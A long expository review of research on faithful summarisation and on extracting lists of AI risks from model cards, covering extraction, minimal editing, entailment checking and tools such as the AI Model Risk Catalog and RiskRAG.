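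The choice of sentences can also slant a summary, even when every reference in it is clear. One summary of an article about a steak-eating contest could leave readers believing that football players and wrestlers had won it. People often disagree about such cases. At least one of two annotators called 149 summaries misleading, but both did so for only 79. A string search cannot find this fault or an omission, because both depend on sentences the system left out.

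### Separating better writing from more copying

If copying reduces errors, a new summariser might look more faithful only because it copies more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) designed a way to check this in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They sorted pairs of news sentences and headlines by how many of the headline's words came from the article, divided the pairs into four groups, and trained a copy of the same model on each group. None of the four models was trained specifically for faithfulness, so their results show how faithful to expect a summariser to be at different levels of copying. People judged 200 headlines from each model.

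| Training examples | Words copied | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These results form a curve against which to compare other systems. Ladhak and colleagues call the difference between a system's score and the curve its effective faithfulness. They tested two existing methods for reducing errors. Loss truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts least well, and DAE training ignores words that a checker flags as unsupported. The expected scores below come from drawing straight lines between neighbouring points on the curve.

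| System | Words copied | Judged faithful | Expected at that level of copying | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all examples | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from the two existing methods, loss truncation and DAE training, came from copying more. Their results on headlines support only the narrower claim that neither method did better than a model trained on examples with about the same amount of copying. Going from 76% to 80% copied words raises the expected score by less than a point, but loss truncation scored almost four points higher than the model trained on all examples, so more copying alone does not account for its gain. With only 200 headlines per system, differences of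 about a point could be chance. On a second collection, of how-to articles, DAE training scored higher than expected for its amount of copying.

The selector, the researchers' own system, took the four models' headlines for each article, used a trained detector to reject those that seemed unfaithful, and chose the remaining headline that copied least. It was slightly more faithful than the model trained on all examples, although it copied much less.

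When human judgements replaced the detector, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, with only 64% of their words copied. At least one of the four models had therefore written a faithful headline for almost every article, and the difficulty was in recognising it. Extraction is most useful where detectors are unreliable, as they still are for subtle errors.

The experiment counted individual copied words rather than whole copied sentences. Even for the model that copied 87% of its words, annotators judged about 11% of the headlines unfaithful, because a model can rearrange words from the source into a false statement.

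### Extracting first and writing afterwards

Many developers want summaries that read more smoothly than a list of copied sentences. In a hybrid system, one step selects material from the source and another writes the summary from that material.

Slobodkin and colleagues divide the work into three steps. A model selects spans from the documents, groups them so that each group can become one sentence, and then writes the sentences one at a time. The spans selected for a sentence automatically become its citation. They compared this with Gao and colleagues' method, in which a model cites whole documents as it writes. Both methods used an early version of Gemini.

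| Task and method | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Time to check a text |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, citing while writing | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summaries, selecting first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Answers, citing while writing | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answers, selecting first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Selecting source spans before writing made the texts much faster to check. In the answers, the cited material averaged 48 tokens per sentence, down from 2,153. Support improved for answers but fell for summaries, though the summary comparison is not quite fair because support is easier to find in a whole document than in a short span. Of the 109 sentences that annotators judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often right next to the selected span. The model had access to the surrounding text while writing and sometimes used it.

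In *ArgHiTZ at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, Cuadron Cortes, Sagasti and colleagues also favour extracting the essential sentences before writing an answer. They compared two systems that work this way with a single prompt, in the competition that VerbatimRAG entered. The system that picked the sentences with a ranking model instead of a prompt did best.

Extraction helps less when the extracted sentences only guide the summary. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had GPT-4.1 extract important sentences and then write a summary from those sentences and the full document. Two doctoral students rated the results from 1 to 5. The extract-first summaries scored 3.98 for faithfulness, the lowest of the five systems they rated, and 2.77 for completeness. GPT-5, given a plain request for a summary, scored 4.42 for faithfulness and 4.48 for completeness. GPT-5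 is a different model, so the method explains only part of the gap.

One source explained how to cut vegetables into thin sticks, but the extract-first summary left out the step in which the cook cuts the slices into sticks. Yuan and Zhang attribute the omission to the extraction, which had excluded that step. The full document was still in the prompt, but the model did not use it to restore the step. An LLM judge gave the extract-first summaries 4.99 out of 5 for faithfulness, slightly more than it gave GPT-5's summaries, so an automatic evaluation would not have revealed the weakness.

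A system can also print a verbatim quotation beside each sentence the model writes. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with clinical claims, considering only those with at least one quotation that passed an exact-match check. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported each claim. By a strict standard, they supported 36% of claims by GPT-4.1 mini, 62% by GPT-5.4 mini and 79% by GPT-5 mini. By a lenient standard, they supported at least 87% for all three models.

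Longer claims tended to have weaker support. For GPT-5.4 mini, the strict rate was 77% for claims of fewer than 25 words and 52% for those of 35 words or more. A long sentence contains more statements, and a quotation may cover only some of them. Readers who see a genuine quotation beside a claim may trust the claim more than they should. In a list of risks, showing only the quotation is often simpler.

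Long and colleagues tried to make models copy more without forcing them to. They compared three prompts. One asked for relevant sentences from the source in a sensible order, another also let the model add short transitions, and the third had the model write an answer and revise it until it copied enough. With DeepSeek-V3, average faithfulness scores from two automatic detectors were:

| Prompt | Faithfulness score |
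|---|---|
| Ordinary answer with citations | 74.6 |
| Copied sentences only | 91.0 |
| Copied sentences with transitions | 80.5 |
| Revised until it copied enough | 88.9 |

Adding transitions lowered the score by more than ten points, even though they were supposed to add no facts. Two of the other three models also scored lower with transitions, while the smallest, Mistral 7B, scored slightly higher. Words such as "therefore" can add a connection that is not in the source. The detectors may also favour copied text, so the true differences may be smaller. Ladhak and colleagues found that several automatic measures gave higher scores to systems that copied more.

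The researchers then used the answers that copied more as good examples for preference training, the method that Lakara and colleagues used with corrupted summaries. This training needed only 365 questions. On FaithEval, a test in which passages contradict what models have learned, the trained version of Llama 3 8B answered 92.8% of questions in line with the passage. The best competing method, which used 18,000 training examples, scored 80.2%.

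That comparison favours the copying method, because 241 of its 365 training questions came from FaithEval, although the researchers excluded those questions from the test. On another collection, which had supplied the competing method's training examples, the competing method scored 88.9% and the copying method 83.6%. The copying method still beat every method that had not trained on that collection, the best of which scored 74.4%, so it probably does make models rely more on the passage. But the trained model can still write words that are not in the source, so a developer who needs a guarantee that the text was copied still has to check the output against the source.

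## Editing extracted sentences as little as possible

If the risks in the invented model card (S2, S3 and S4) are copied word for word, the reader has to guess what "it" is, which languages are the "other" ones, and whose test found the wrong dosages. The entries also have different grammatical subjects, which makes them awkward to compare with entries from another model's card.

Minimal standardisation fixes these problems by making only the edits on a short permitted list. Once a sentence is edited, the guarantee from the copying step no longer holds, so its meaning needs checking again.

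A model asked to make only small edits to a text can still change its meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, with requests ranging from general improvement to grammar correction only. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because the perks did not outweigh the cons. In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The models also received an expert's comments on each draft, and they changed the essays' emotional tone even more when they revised without those comments.

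### The permitted edits

The table lists the edits from safest to riskiest. The order is a judgement, based partly on the studies below, and the examples are invented.

| Edit | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Strip formatting | Remove bullets, line breaks and footnote marks | "14" followed by footnote mark 1 becomes "141" |
| Fill in a pronoun or missing subject from the same document | "It may underperform" becomes "The model may underperform" | The wrong referent, or unnecessary detail |
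| Fix the grammatical form | "Not evaluated on legal documents" becomes "has not been evaluated on legal documents" | A change of tense or certainty |
| Split a compound sentence | "It may miss negations and misread dates in long texts" becomes two entries | A hedge or condition stays with only one half |
| Shorten | "In our test of 200 summaries, 14 were wrong" becomes "14 summaries were wrong" | A lost qualifier |

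Code can strip formatting without a model, but some formatting carries meaning. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a list item that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources". It could be advice or a report of what a company has done, and a reader can tell which only from the line that introduces the list. The code should keep that line with each item it copies.

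### Filling in what a sentence refers to

Decontextualisation means rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) requires that a reader can interpret the new sentence without any context, and that it is true in the same circumstances as the original was in its context. For example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" needs the names of the team, Croatia, and the competition, the football World Cup.

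The definition covers what a sentence states but not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the sentence about the lost final implies that it has not. The edited version does not have to preserve that implication.

Annotators applied the definition to more than 11,000 Wikipedia sentences for the training data. About 60% needed small edits to make sense alone, 31% already made sense alone, and 9% could not be fixed with small edits. One sentence in this last group began "The metals' ratios are even greater", which depends on a comparison in the previous sentence. The share of sentences that cannot be fixed is probably higher in documents about risk. Choi and colleagues chose Wikipedia because news and literature had been harder to edit this way in a pilot, and they found technical articles harder than popular ones.

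They also trained a model to make the edits. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 sentences that both people and the model had edited, and judged 67.5% of the model's versions correct and sufficiently clear, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. When the model failed, it usually left something unexplained, and it seldom added anything false.

A model trained on the same data preserved meaning less well in other kinds of text. In *Concise Answers to Complex Questions*, Potluri, Xu and Choi (2023) used such a model on explanatory answers, most of them from a Reddit forum, and examined 50 of its edits. Of these, 44 made the sentence clear on its own, but only 42 preserved its meaning, so about one edit in six introduced an error. Newer models may do better, but a developer would need to test that before printing their edits unchecked.

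Deciding how much to add is also difficult. *Molecular Facts* gives the example of Ann Jansson, whose name alone does not identify her. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" probably does. Adding her birth date and club would also identify her, but a checker would have to verify both details, and an error in either would make the whole statement wrong. *Molecular Facts* therefore recommends the smallest addition that removes the ambiguity, preferably a detail that most documents about the person would contain.

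Models find this balance hard to strike. The researchers compared three prompts on statements about people who share a name, and judged 25 statements by hand:

| Prompt | About right | Too much added | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request to add context | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Request with stricter rules | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| Identify the ambiguity first, then resolve it | 52% | 24% | 24% |

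The sample is small and the names were a deliberately hard case. On ordinary chatbot answers, the model added too much to 9.6% of statements with the simple prompt and 1.7% with the stricter one. The stricter prompt suits a list of risks better, because a reader can notice an unclear reference and look it up, whereas an unnecessary addition looks like part of the source.

The two-step prompt also relies on what the model already knows about people with the same name, and Metropolitansky and Larson object that this can introduce inaccuracies. For a list of risks, every added word should come from the document itself.

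Sometimes a sentence's meaning is unclear even in context. In "They will update the policy next year", for example, the surrounding text may not identify who "they" are. Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, uses a model to check whether a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation, and leaves the sentence out if they would not. When Claimify adds inferred words, it often puts them in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

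The source supported 99% of Claimify's claims, compared with 89% to 99% for three other methods. This is weak evidence that the ambiguity step helps, because VeriScore has no such step and also reached 99%. However, VeriScore captured 56% of the checkable details in the text, while Claimify captured 88%.

The brackets are worth adopting for risk lists because they show readers exactly what the editor added. An unclear sentence may be the only mention of a serious risk, so printing it unedited with the sentences around it is safer than leaving it out.

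### Splitting and shortening

Splitting a sentence forces the editor to decide which words belong together. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each. Splitting the sentence into two entries means choosing one of these readings, so it should stay whole unless the rest of the document makes clear which is meant.

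Studies of text simplification show that shortening is riskier still. In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) had annotators compare original sentences with simpler versions and look for information that had been added (insertions), removed (deletions) or altered (substitutions). The sentence pairs came from Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and from news stories that professionals had rewritten for inexperienced readers. The table shows the share of sentences with each kind of change, excluding trivial ones, for the human versions and for T5, a language model trained on such pairs.

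| Change | Wikipedia, people | Wikipedia, T5 | News, people | News, T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 6.6% | 2.4% | 31.3% | 16.6% |
| Deletion | 21.5% | 17.6% | 83.7% | 70.6% |
| Substitution | 7.6% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.9% |

Many of these changes are not errors, because they removed only minor details. The news figures also overstate the loss, because the professionals rewrote whole articles and could move a detail into the next sentence. Of the five models tested, T5 was the most faithful to the source. Another, Access, made substitutions in 27% of its Wikipedia sentences.

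The more an editor shortened a sentence, the more meaning it tended to lose. Human-edited Wikipedia sentences that kept all their important information were on average 3% longer than the originals. Those that lost a minor detail were 22% shorter, and those that lost the main idea were 36% shorter.

Removing a few words can change what a sentence means. One original sentence allowed people to add cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence left out those four words, so it appeared to permit changes to the unmodified version as well. Because a sentence like this still reads well, readers can notice the omission only by comparing it with the original.

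A shortened claim can also look complete when it is not. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views. One claim extracted from it is "John Smith supports government regulations". Smith might oppose regulation of healthcare, but nothing in the claim suggests that a qualification is missing.

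### What has to survive

Whatever else an edit changes, it has to preserve six things:

- **Negation.** "We found no evidence that it leaks personal data" cannot become "leaks personal data", even if every other entry in the list begins with a verb.
- **Hedges and frequency.** "May", "perhaps" and "often" say how strong a claim is.
- **Numbers, with their denominators and precision.** "14 of 200" cannot become "14". Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, gives the example of "roughly 1.5 percent" changed to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49% fits the original but makes the edited version false.
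- **Conditions.** These include the version, dose, language or type of document to which a statement applies.
- **Who says it.** "Our test" in the model card means the developer's test. Devaraj and colleagues found news simplifications that added "experts said" where the original sentence mentioned no expert.
- **Whether the source reports a result, an expectation or a lack of testing.** In one of Devaraj and colleagues' medical examples, the original reported "no difference" in complication rates. The model's version said there was "not enough evidence" to determine whether there was an important difference.

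The last example presents a finding as something unknown. Entry (c) of the flawed list has the opposite error, because it presents an untested case as a failure.

### The finished list

The model card can now become a standard list. Each entry begins with a verb, as is common in catalogues of risks, and completes the sentence that the heading starts: "According to its developer, the model:".

| Original sentence | Edited entry | Basis |
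|---|---|---|
| It may underperform on text in other languages. | may underperform on text in languages other than English | Possible; no result given |
| In our test of 200 medical summaries, 14 contained a wrong dosage. | gave a wrong dosage in 14 of 200 medical summaries tested | Observed in the developer's test |
| It has not been evaluated on legal documents. | has not been evaluated on legal documents | Untested |

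In S2, the heading replaces "It", and the word "English" comes from S1. The edited entry keeps "may" and does not name particular languages, because the card names none.

S3 needs the most editing. The model becomes the subject, and the count moves next to its denominator. "Gave" is correct only if the model wrote the 200 summaries, which is the natural reading of a card about that model. The past tense and the word "tested" keep the sentence from reading as a general claim about the model. The edited entry no longer shows that the developer ran the test, so the last column does.

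The only edit to S4 is the removal of its pronoun. Changing it to "may fail on legal documents" would match the first entry, but the card does not indicate how likely failure is.

S5 is not in the list because it reports that the developer looked for a problem and found no evidence of one. A selection step may still pick it, since it concerns a possible risk. S5 would be useful to a hospital that wants to know whether the developer looked for privacy problems, so the software can print it unedited under a separate heading, such as "Looked for and not found".

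### Minimal editing compared with free rewriting

Potluri and colleagues come closest to a direct test of whether small edits are more faithful than free rewriting. They compared four summaries of each of 175 explanatory answers. One consisted of sentences that people had selected, and another of the same sentences after decontextualisation. GPT-3 and Pegasus, an older summarisation model, wrote the other two freely. The table shows the share of favourable ratings.

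| Summary | Fluent | Answers the question | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences | 85.5% | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Copied sentences, edited | 88.6% | 66.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-3 | 94.1% | 67.8% | 85.3% |
| Pegasus | 89.7% | 62.5% | 83.2% |

The editing model changed only 63 of the 175 summaries. In those, it raised fluency from 83.6% to 93.7% and the share that fully answered the question from 56.6% to 70.4%, while faithfulness stayed about the same. One copied sentence gave the cause of car sickness as "these parts" sending conflicting information. Replacing the phrase with "the eyes, ears, and muscles" turned a partial answer into a full one.

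The results do not show that minimal editing is more faithful than free rewriting, but they are a poor test of the errors that matter most in a list of risks. Annotators called a summary faithful if it captured the main idea of the answer, so a summary could drop a "may" and still pass. Copied sentences scored only 84% by this standard, probably because some selections left out part of the main idea.

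Two older papers more clearly support staying close to the source. *Contextualized Rewriting for Text Summarization* (2021) had three people rate 30 sets of summaries. Rewriting extracted sentences made them more readable without making them less faithful, and the rewritten summaries were more faithful than those of a comparable model that wrote freely. That system paraphrased more than the edit list here allows. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) varied how much the same models copied from the same documents, and described a trade-off between new wording and factual accuracy.

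None of the three compares minimal editing with free rewriting by a current model, and there still seems to be no such comparison on documents about risk. The better evidence for minimal editing is that its errors are easier to find.

### Checking each edit

Kaliutau tested this with 80 short passages. In each, a single edit changed the strength, frequency or precision of one claim, for example from "some streams" to "all streams". In one version the rest of the passage stayed the same, and in another a model reworded everything except the altered sentence. Four language models then judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. The right answer was always no, and the table shows how often they said yes.

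| Judge | Only the claim changed | Other sentences reworded too | Reworded, judge given a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

Every judge missed the same change more often when the surrounding text had also been rewritten. DeepSeek detected one change from "often" to "always" but rated it minor and approved the passage. The rewriting may also have altered other claims, but that would have given the judges more reason to reject the passages.

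The judges' checklist covered each fact, qualification, negation, frequency, scope and causal claim. It helped greatly, but Kaliutau did not test it on fully reworded passages that kept their meaning, so it may cause false alarms. For extracted sentences, a false alarm does little harm because the software can print the original sentence instead.

A developer can combine these findings into a short procedure:

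1. Store the original sentence and show it beside the edited entry.
2. Have code flag every content word (such as a noun, verb, adjective or number) that is in the entry but not in the original sentence. The code should also flag any number, negation, hedge or condition that has disappeared.
3. Test whether the original, read in context, entails the entry, and whether the entry entails the original.
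4. If an edit fails, print the original sentence, with its neighbours if it needs them.

The code flags "English" in S2, finds the word in S1 and accepts it. It also flags "gave" in S3. That word appears nowhere in the card, so a person confirms that the model wrote the summaries. The entailment test is still necessary because a word check cannot catch rearranged words.

Each direction of the entailment test catches a different fault. If an editor drops "may" from S2, the new entry entails the original, since a model that does underperform also may underperform, but the original does not entail the new entry. If the editor changes S3 to "gave a wrong dosage in some medical summaries", the original entails the new entry, but the new entry does not entail the original because it omits the numbers. The checker also needs S1 and the list's heading, or it will reject even the correct version of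 S2.

*Molecular Facts* used a two-way test to compare edits by its three prompts, which all had the same task. Any two prompts produced equivalent statements in only 27–36% of cases. A shortened entry also fails the test if it loses any information. Empty phrases such as "it should be noted that" can be cut, but a person should approve any larger cut. When an editor splits a sentence, the checker should test the new entries together, because no single entry contains the whole original.

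The choice of checker matters too. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand. A small entailment model's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims in one set-up and 12 in another, while those from GPT-4o with a purpose-written prompt differed on five. Similarity scores are a poor alternative. Devaraj and colleagues found that BERTScore tracked the severity of deletions well (a correlation of −0.75, where −1 would be perfect) but barely registered substitutions (−0.13), so it could easily miss a changed number.

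If an edit fails and the developer wants the model to try again, each attempt should start from the stored original, because errors accumulate when a model edits its own output. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on series of reversible changes to documents, such as splitting a set of accounts by category and merging it again. The three best models scored 94–97% for matching the original document after one change and its reversal, but 72–81% after ten such pairs. Those tasks were much larger than filling in a pronoun, so the rates do not apply here, but starting from the original each time avoids the problem and has no drawback.

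## Lists of risks drawn from documents

The list made from the invented model card has three entries, which one person can check against the card in a minute. Real projects draw hundreds or thousands of entries from long documents. Few people want to do that by hand, and a missing or invented entry is hard to notice in a list that long.

For *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology searched 13 documents for proposed ways to reduce the risks of AI, and gathered 831 measures. The documents ranged from a Californian bill with 10 measures to a US government risk profile with 203. The researchers compared lists extracted by language models with lists an author had extracted by hand. They found that the models would sometimes "confabulate, combine, or omit" measures, so people did the extraction instead.

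The team had planned to rely heavily on AI, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the project. It used models including Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3, and discovered the problems only partway through the work. The researchers then rechecked the documents by hand to confirm that the database contained every measure and no spurious ones. Neither account gives error rates, so the project shows that models made all three kinds of error but not how often.

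The researchers copied each measure's name and description word for word where the document supplied them. Otherwise they wrote a name themselves, and either used an excerpt as the description or gave no description.

The models were more useful for suggesting a measure's category. A wrong category is easier to catch than a wrong extraction, because a reviewer can check a category using only the entry and the list of categories, but has to reread the whole document to find a missing entry.

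MIT researchers maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database of risks from published frameworks. It grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025, according to its *Repository Update* (2025). Readers can check an entry only if they can find the passage it came from, so each entry needs at least a quotation and a page number.

### Risks that the document does not name

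Documents about AI tend to name the same risks, such as bias, privacy leaks and misuse, so a model can extend almost any list of AI risks with plausible entries it learned in training. An invented entry fits into a list more easily than an invented sentence fits into a paragraph, because list entries don't have to connect to each other.

Asking for a set number of risks can lead a model to invent more of them. If a user asks for ten risks and the document names three, the model must either list fewer than ten or add seven that the document doesn't name. In tests by Belem and colleagues, models often wrote summaries on topics missing from the source, even when they were allowed to decline. But there seems to be no experiment that varies the number of risks requested and counts the invented ones, so the size of this effect is unknown.

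The nearest evidence comes from *LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a model finds risks where there are none. It pairs descriptions of AI uses with types of risk. In 200 pairs, the risk had led to a real incident. ChatGPT wrote another 120 pairs in which the risk was not supposed to apply, such as unfair discrimination by a system that changes a car's lane only when its sensors report safe distances.

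GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, recognised 199 of the 200 real risks but also accepted 32 of the 120 unrelated ones. When the researchers reworded the claim to say that the risk did *not* apply, the model still found a risk in 55 of the 120 unrelated pairs. It gave only arguments in favour of its verdict. The researchers checked 75 of its citations by hand, and only a third gave the exact title of a real paper.

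Some of ChatGPT's unrelated pairs may be debatable, so the exact error rates are uncertain. Debatable pairs are less likely to explain why the rates changed with the wording, because the pairs stayed the same. A model that finds a risk in nearly any use would probably also find too many risks in a document, although this experiment did not test extraction.

LITMUS, the researchers' own system, searches the web for evidence. It turns each pair of a risk and a use into a claim that the risk applies to the use, splits the claim into parts, and has a model label each search result as supporting or refuting a part. It then combines the labels into a verdict. With the ordinary wording, LITMUS accepted 33 unrelated risks, about as many as GPT-OSS did. With the negative wording, it accepted only 11 but missed 23 of the real ones.

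LITMUS can help a developer decide whether a risk is plausible, but not whether a document mentions it, so the invented entry about gender stereotypes could easily pass.

LITMUS also treats missing evidence as evidence against a risk, rejecting the risk when there is too little evidence to decide. One pair was based on the property company Zillow, which closed a division because its price predictions were inaccurate. The search found research on accurate price prediction, so LITMUS rejected the risk. Entry (c) in the flawed list contains the opposite mistake, since it reports a missing test as a failed one. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that new risks, which few people have written about, will often fail the LITMUS check.

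### What a fixed format does to hedges

Entries in a list usually share a grammatical form, which makes them easier to compare. The form can also change what they claim.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) draws its entries from model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks, but about 85% of these sections had no substantive information, usually because the developer had not filled in the template. The correct list of risks for such a card is empty, and the researchers' prompt allowed for this by having GPT-4o first decide whether the section discussed any risks.

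If it did, GPT-4o had to copy the exact sentences for reference and turn them into entries of at most 20 words, each with a verb, an object and, if necessary, an explanation. The prompt also warned against changing the meaning. For example, an entry about a model that does not work in some setting should say that it "underperforms" there, not that it "discriminates". The researchers describe the entries as "minimally standardized" and present this as a way to limit misrepresentation.

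However, the prompt required each risk to start with an active verb in the present tense, such as "undermines" or "increases", and explicitly banned starting with the hedge "potentially". One of its examples corrected "Potentially undermines the right to privacy" to "Undermines the right to privacy". This change loses little, because the rest of the entry limits the claim to cases where facial recognition data is not properly secured. The prompt also gave "Underperforms on non-English languages" as an example of a good entry, which is almost identical to entry (a) of the flawed list.

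The table applies the format to the invented card. The entries are constructed and did not come from GPT-4o.

| Original sentence | Entry that fits the format | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| It may underperform on text in other languages. | Underperforms on non-English text | A possibility becomes a finding |
| In our test of 200 medical summaries, 14 contained a wrong dosage. | Gives a wrong dosage in 14 of 200 medical summaries | One test result becomes a general property |
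| It has not been evaluated on legal documents. | Lacks evaluation on legal documents | Nothing important |
| We found no evidence that it leaks personal data from its training set. | None | The right response is to leave it out |

A faithful version of S4 would fit the format, but a model could easily write "Fails on legal documents", which sounds more like the harms in the prompt's examples. S5 is more of a problem because the prompt has categories for risks, mitigations and mixtures of the two, but none for a harm that the developer looked for and did not find. A model that lists S5 as a risk will probably drop the negation and write "Leaks personal data".

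When a list of risks leaves out "may", readers cannot tell which harms a developer measured and which it only suspected. The format can reasonably be defended on the grounds that Rao and colleagues define a risk as the chance of harm. A reader of their catalogue may therefore take every entry, such as "underperforms on non-English text", as a possibility. The edited list in the previous section makes the distinction between measured and suspected harms clear by keeping "may" and stating the basis for each entry.

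To test the extraction, the researchers refined the prompt until its output matched people's annotations, and reached 90% agreement on a sample of 50 cards. If each card counts once, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 79% to 96%. The paper does not define agreement. If it means that GPT-4o and the annotators identified the same risks, dropping a "may" would not count as a disagreement. The researchers also reviewed all the extracted risks for consistency and accuracy, which should have caught many fabrications but would not have restored the hedges, because the format excluded them.

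### Merging and splitting entries

Combining two risks can change both. Suppose a model merges S2 and S4 into "may underperform on non-English and legal text". The developer expected possible trouble with other languages but reported no expectation about legal documents, yet the merged entry applies "may" to both.

Splitting an entry mainly affects the counts. The catalogue's prompt asks for one risk per entry, so a developer who names six kinds of bias in one sentence adds six entries. Rao and colleagues found that 44% of all the risks developers mentioned concerned discrimination and toxicity. That percentage depends partly on how developers phrase their warnings, and also on copying, because it is calculated from all 37,401 mentions, including those from cards with identical risk sections.

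To remove duplicates from the catalogue, the researchers kept 2,672 cards with unique risk sections, then used software to compare the resulting entries. The software treated two entries as duplicates if their spelling similarity was at least 75 out of 100 and their embedding similarity was above 0.85, and it kept the longer one. This makes sense because the longer entry is more likely to include conditions and other qualifiers.

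Similar spelling doesn't reliably indicate similar meaning, though. "Underperforms on French text" and "Underperforms on Finnish text" score 88 on a common measure of spelling similarity, so only comparing their embeddings could distinguish them.

The researchers found the automatic method only partly effective, so one author removed entries that were too similar within each category, and a second author checked the removals. They took care to keep details such as the particular model or dataset affected. This reduced the catalogue from 3,588 entries to 2,863. People are better than a similarity score at distinguishing a repeated risk from a more specific one, but the researchers still had to decide how much detail mattered, since a hospital might want both language entries where a general reader needs only one.

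Some of the remaining entries, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", are vague because the cards were vague. A faithful list has to keep such entries as they are or leave them out, because any detail a model adds would come from somewhere other than the card.

### Risks borrowed from similar models

The same research group built *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a tool that deliberately adds risks, to help developers whose model cards mention few or none. It takes a description of a model, finds the cards of similar models and reports of related AI incidents, and uses GPT-4o to turn the risks in them into a list. It can drop or adapt a risk that does not apply to the new model.

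For example, when listing risks for a new model trained on Chinese text, RiskRAG might find the entry "underrepresents cultures using non-English languages" in the card of a model trained on English, and change it to "underrepresents cultures using non-Chinese languages". The inference is reasonable, but no document reports this risk for the new model, and its developer may never have considered it.

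Such an entry can be valuable as a suggestion, because it might prompt a developer who had not thought about other languages to test them. The same entry would be an invention in a list of what a model card discloses. A tool of this kind should therefore mark its entries as suggestions until someone has confirmed them.

The researchers tested the first stage of RiskRAG, before it filters and adapts the risks, on some of the most downloaded models. They gave it only a description of each model and compared the risks it suggested with those in the model's actual card. Precision is the share of suggested risks that matched a risk in the card, and recall is the share of the card's risks that RiskRAG suggested. The table shows the results with the embedding model they used in their later studies.

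| Similar cards used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 71% |
| 10 | 20% | 75% |
| 15 | 15% | 78% |

The researchers preferred 10 cards, as a compromise between covering many risks and keeping the list short. With 10 cards, RiskRAG suggested three quarters of the risks in the cards, but four out of five of its suggestions matched none of those risks. The researchers attribute the low precision partly to the cards, which often leave risks out. They examined the results for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the extra risks relevant. They also found repeated entries and risks that applied only to other models. The later stage is supposed to remove both.

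The existing cards did not list risks in RiskRAG's format, so the researchers used RiskRAG's own GPT-4o step to convert them into reference answers. Any error that GPT-4o makes consistently could therefore appear in both the suggestions and the reference answers. If it turned "has not been evaluated on legal documents" into "fails on legal documents" in both, the two would match and count as a success.

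The matching was also loose. Software counted two risks as the same if their BERTScore exceeded 0.6, a threshold the researchers set by comparing scores with their own judgements of relevance. A suggested risk can be relevant and still differ from the card in its certainty or its numbers. The test shows that similar models' cards are a useful source of ideas, but it doesn't show that RiskRAG reports any card accurately.

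### When readers prefer the fuller list

In one study by Rao and colleagues, 50 AI developers read both a RiskRAG report and the risk sections of an ordinary model card, and wrote emails asking a manager to approve a model for use in hiring. Most (74%) preferred the RiskRAG report. The developers rated it 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the card, and rated its information as more reliable.

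In the other study, 115 developers, designers and media professionals chose between pairs of models. Among the developers, 58% preferred RiskRAG, as did 63% of the designers and 70% of the media professionals. Developers who used it named more risks and more ways to reduce them when explaining their choices.

These results suggest that the reports help people think about a model, as intended. They do not show whether the reports are faithful, because the tasks did not include checking entries against their sources. A list with several invented risks would also seem broad and give people more to write about, and its tidy presentation could make the inventions more believable.

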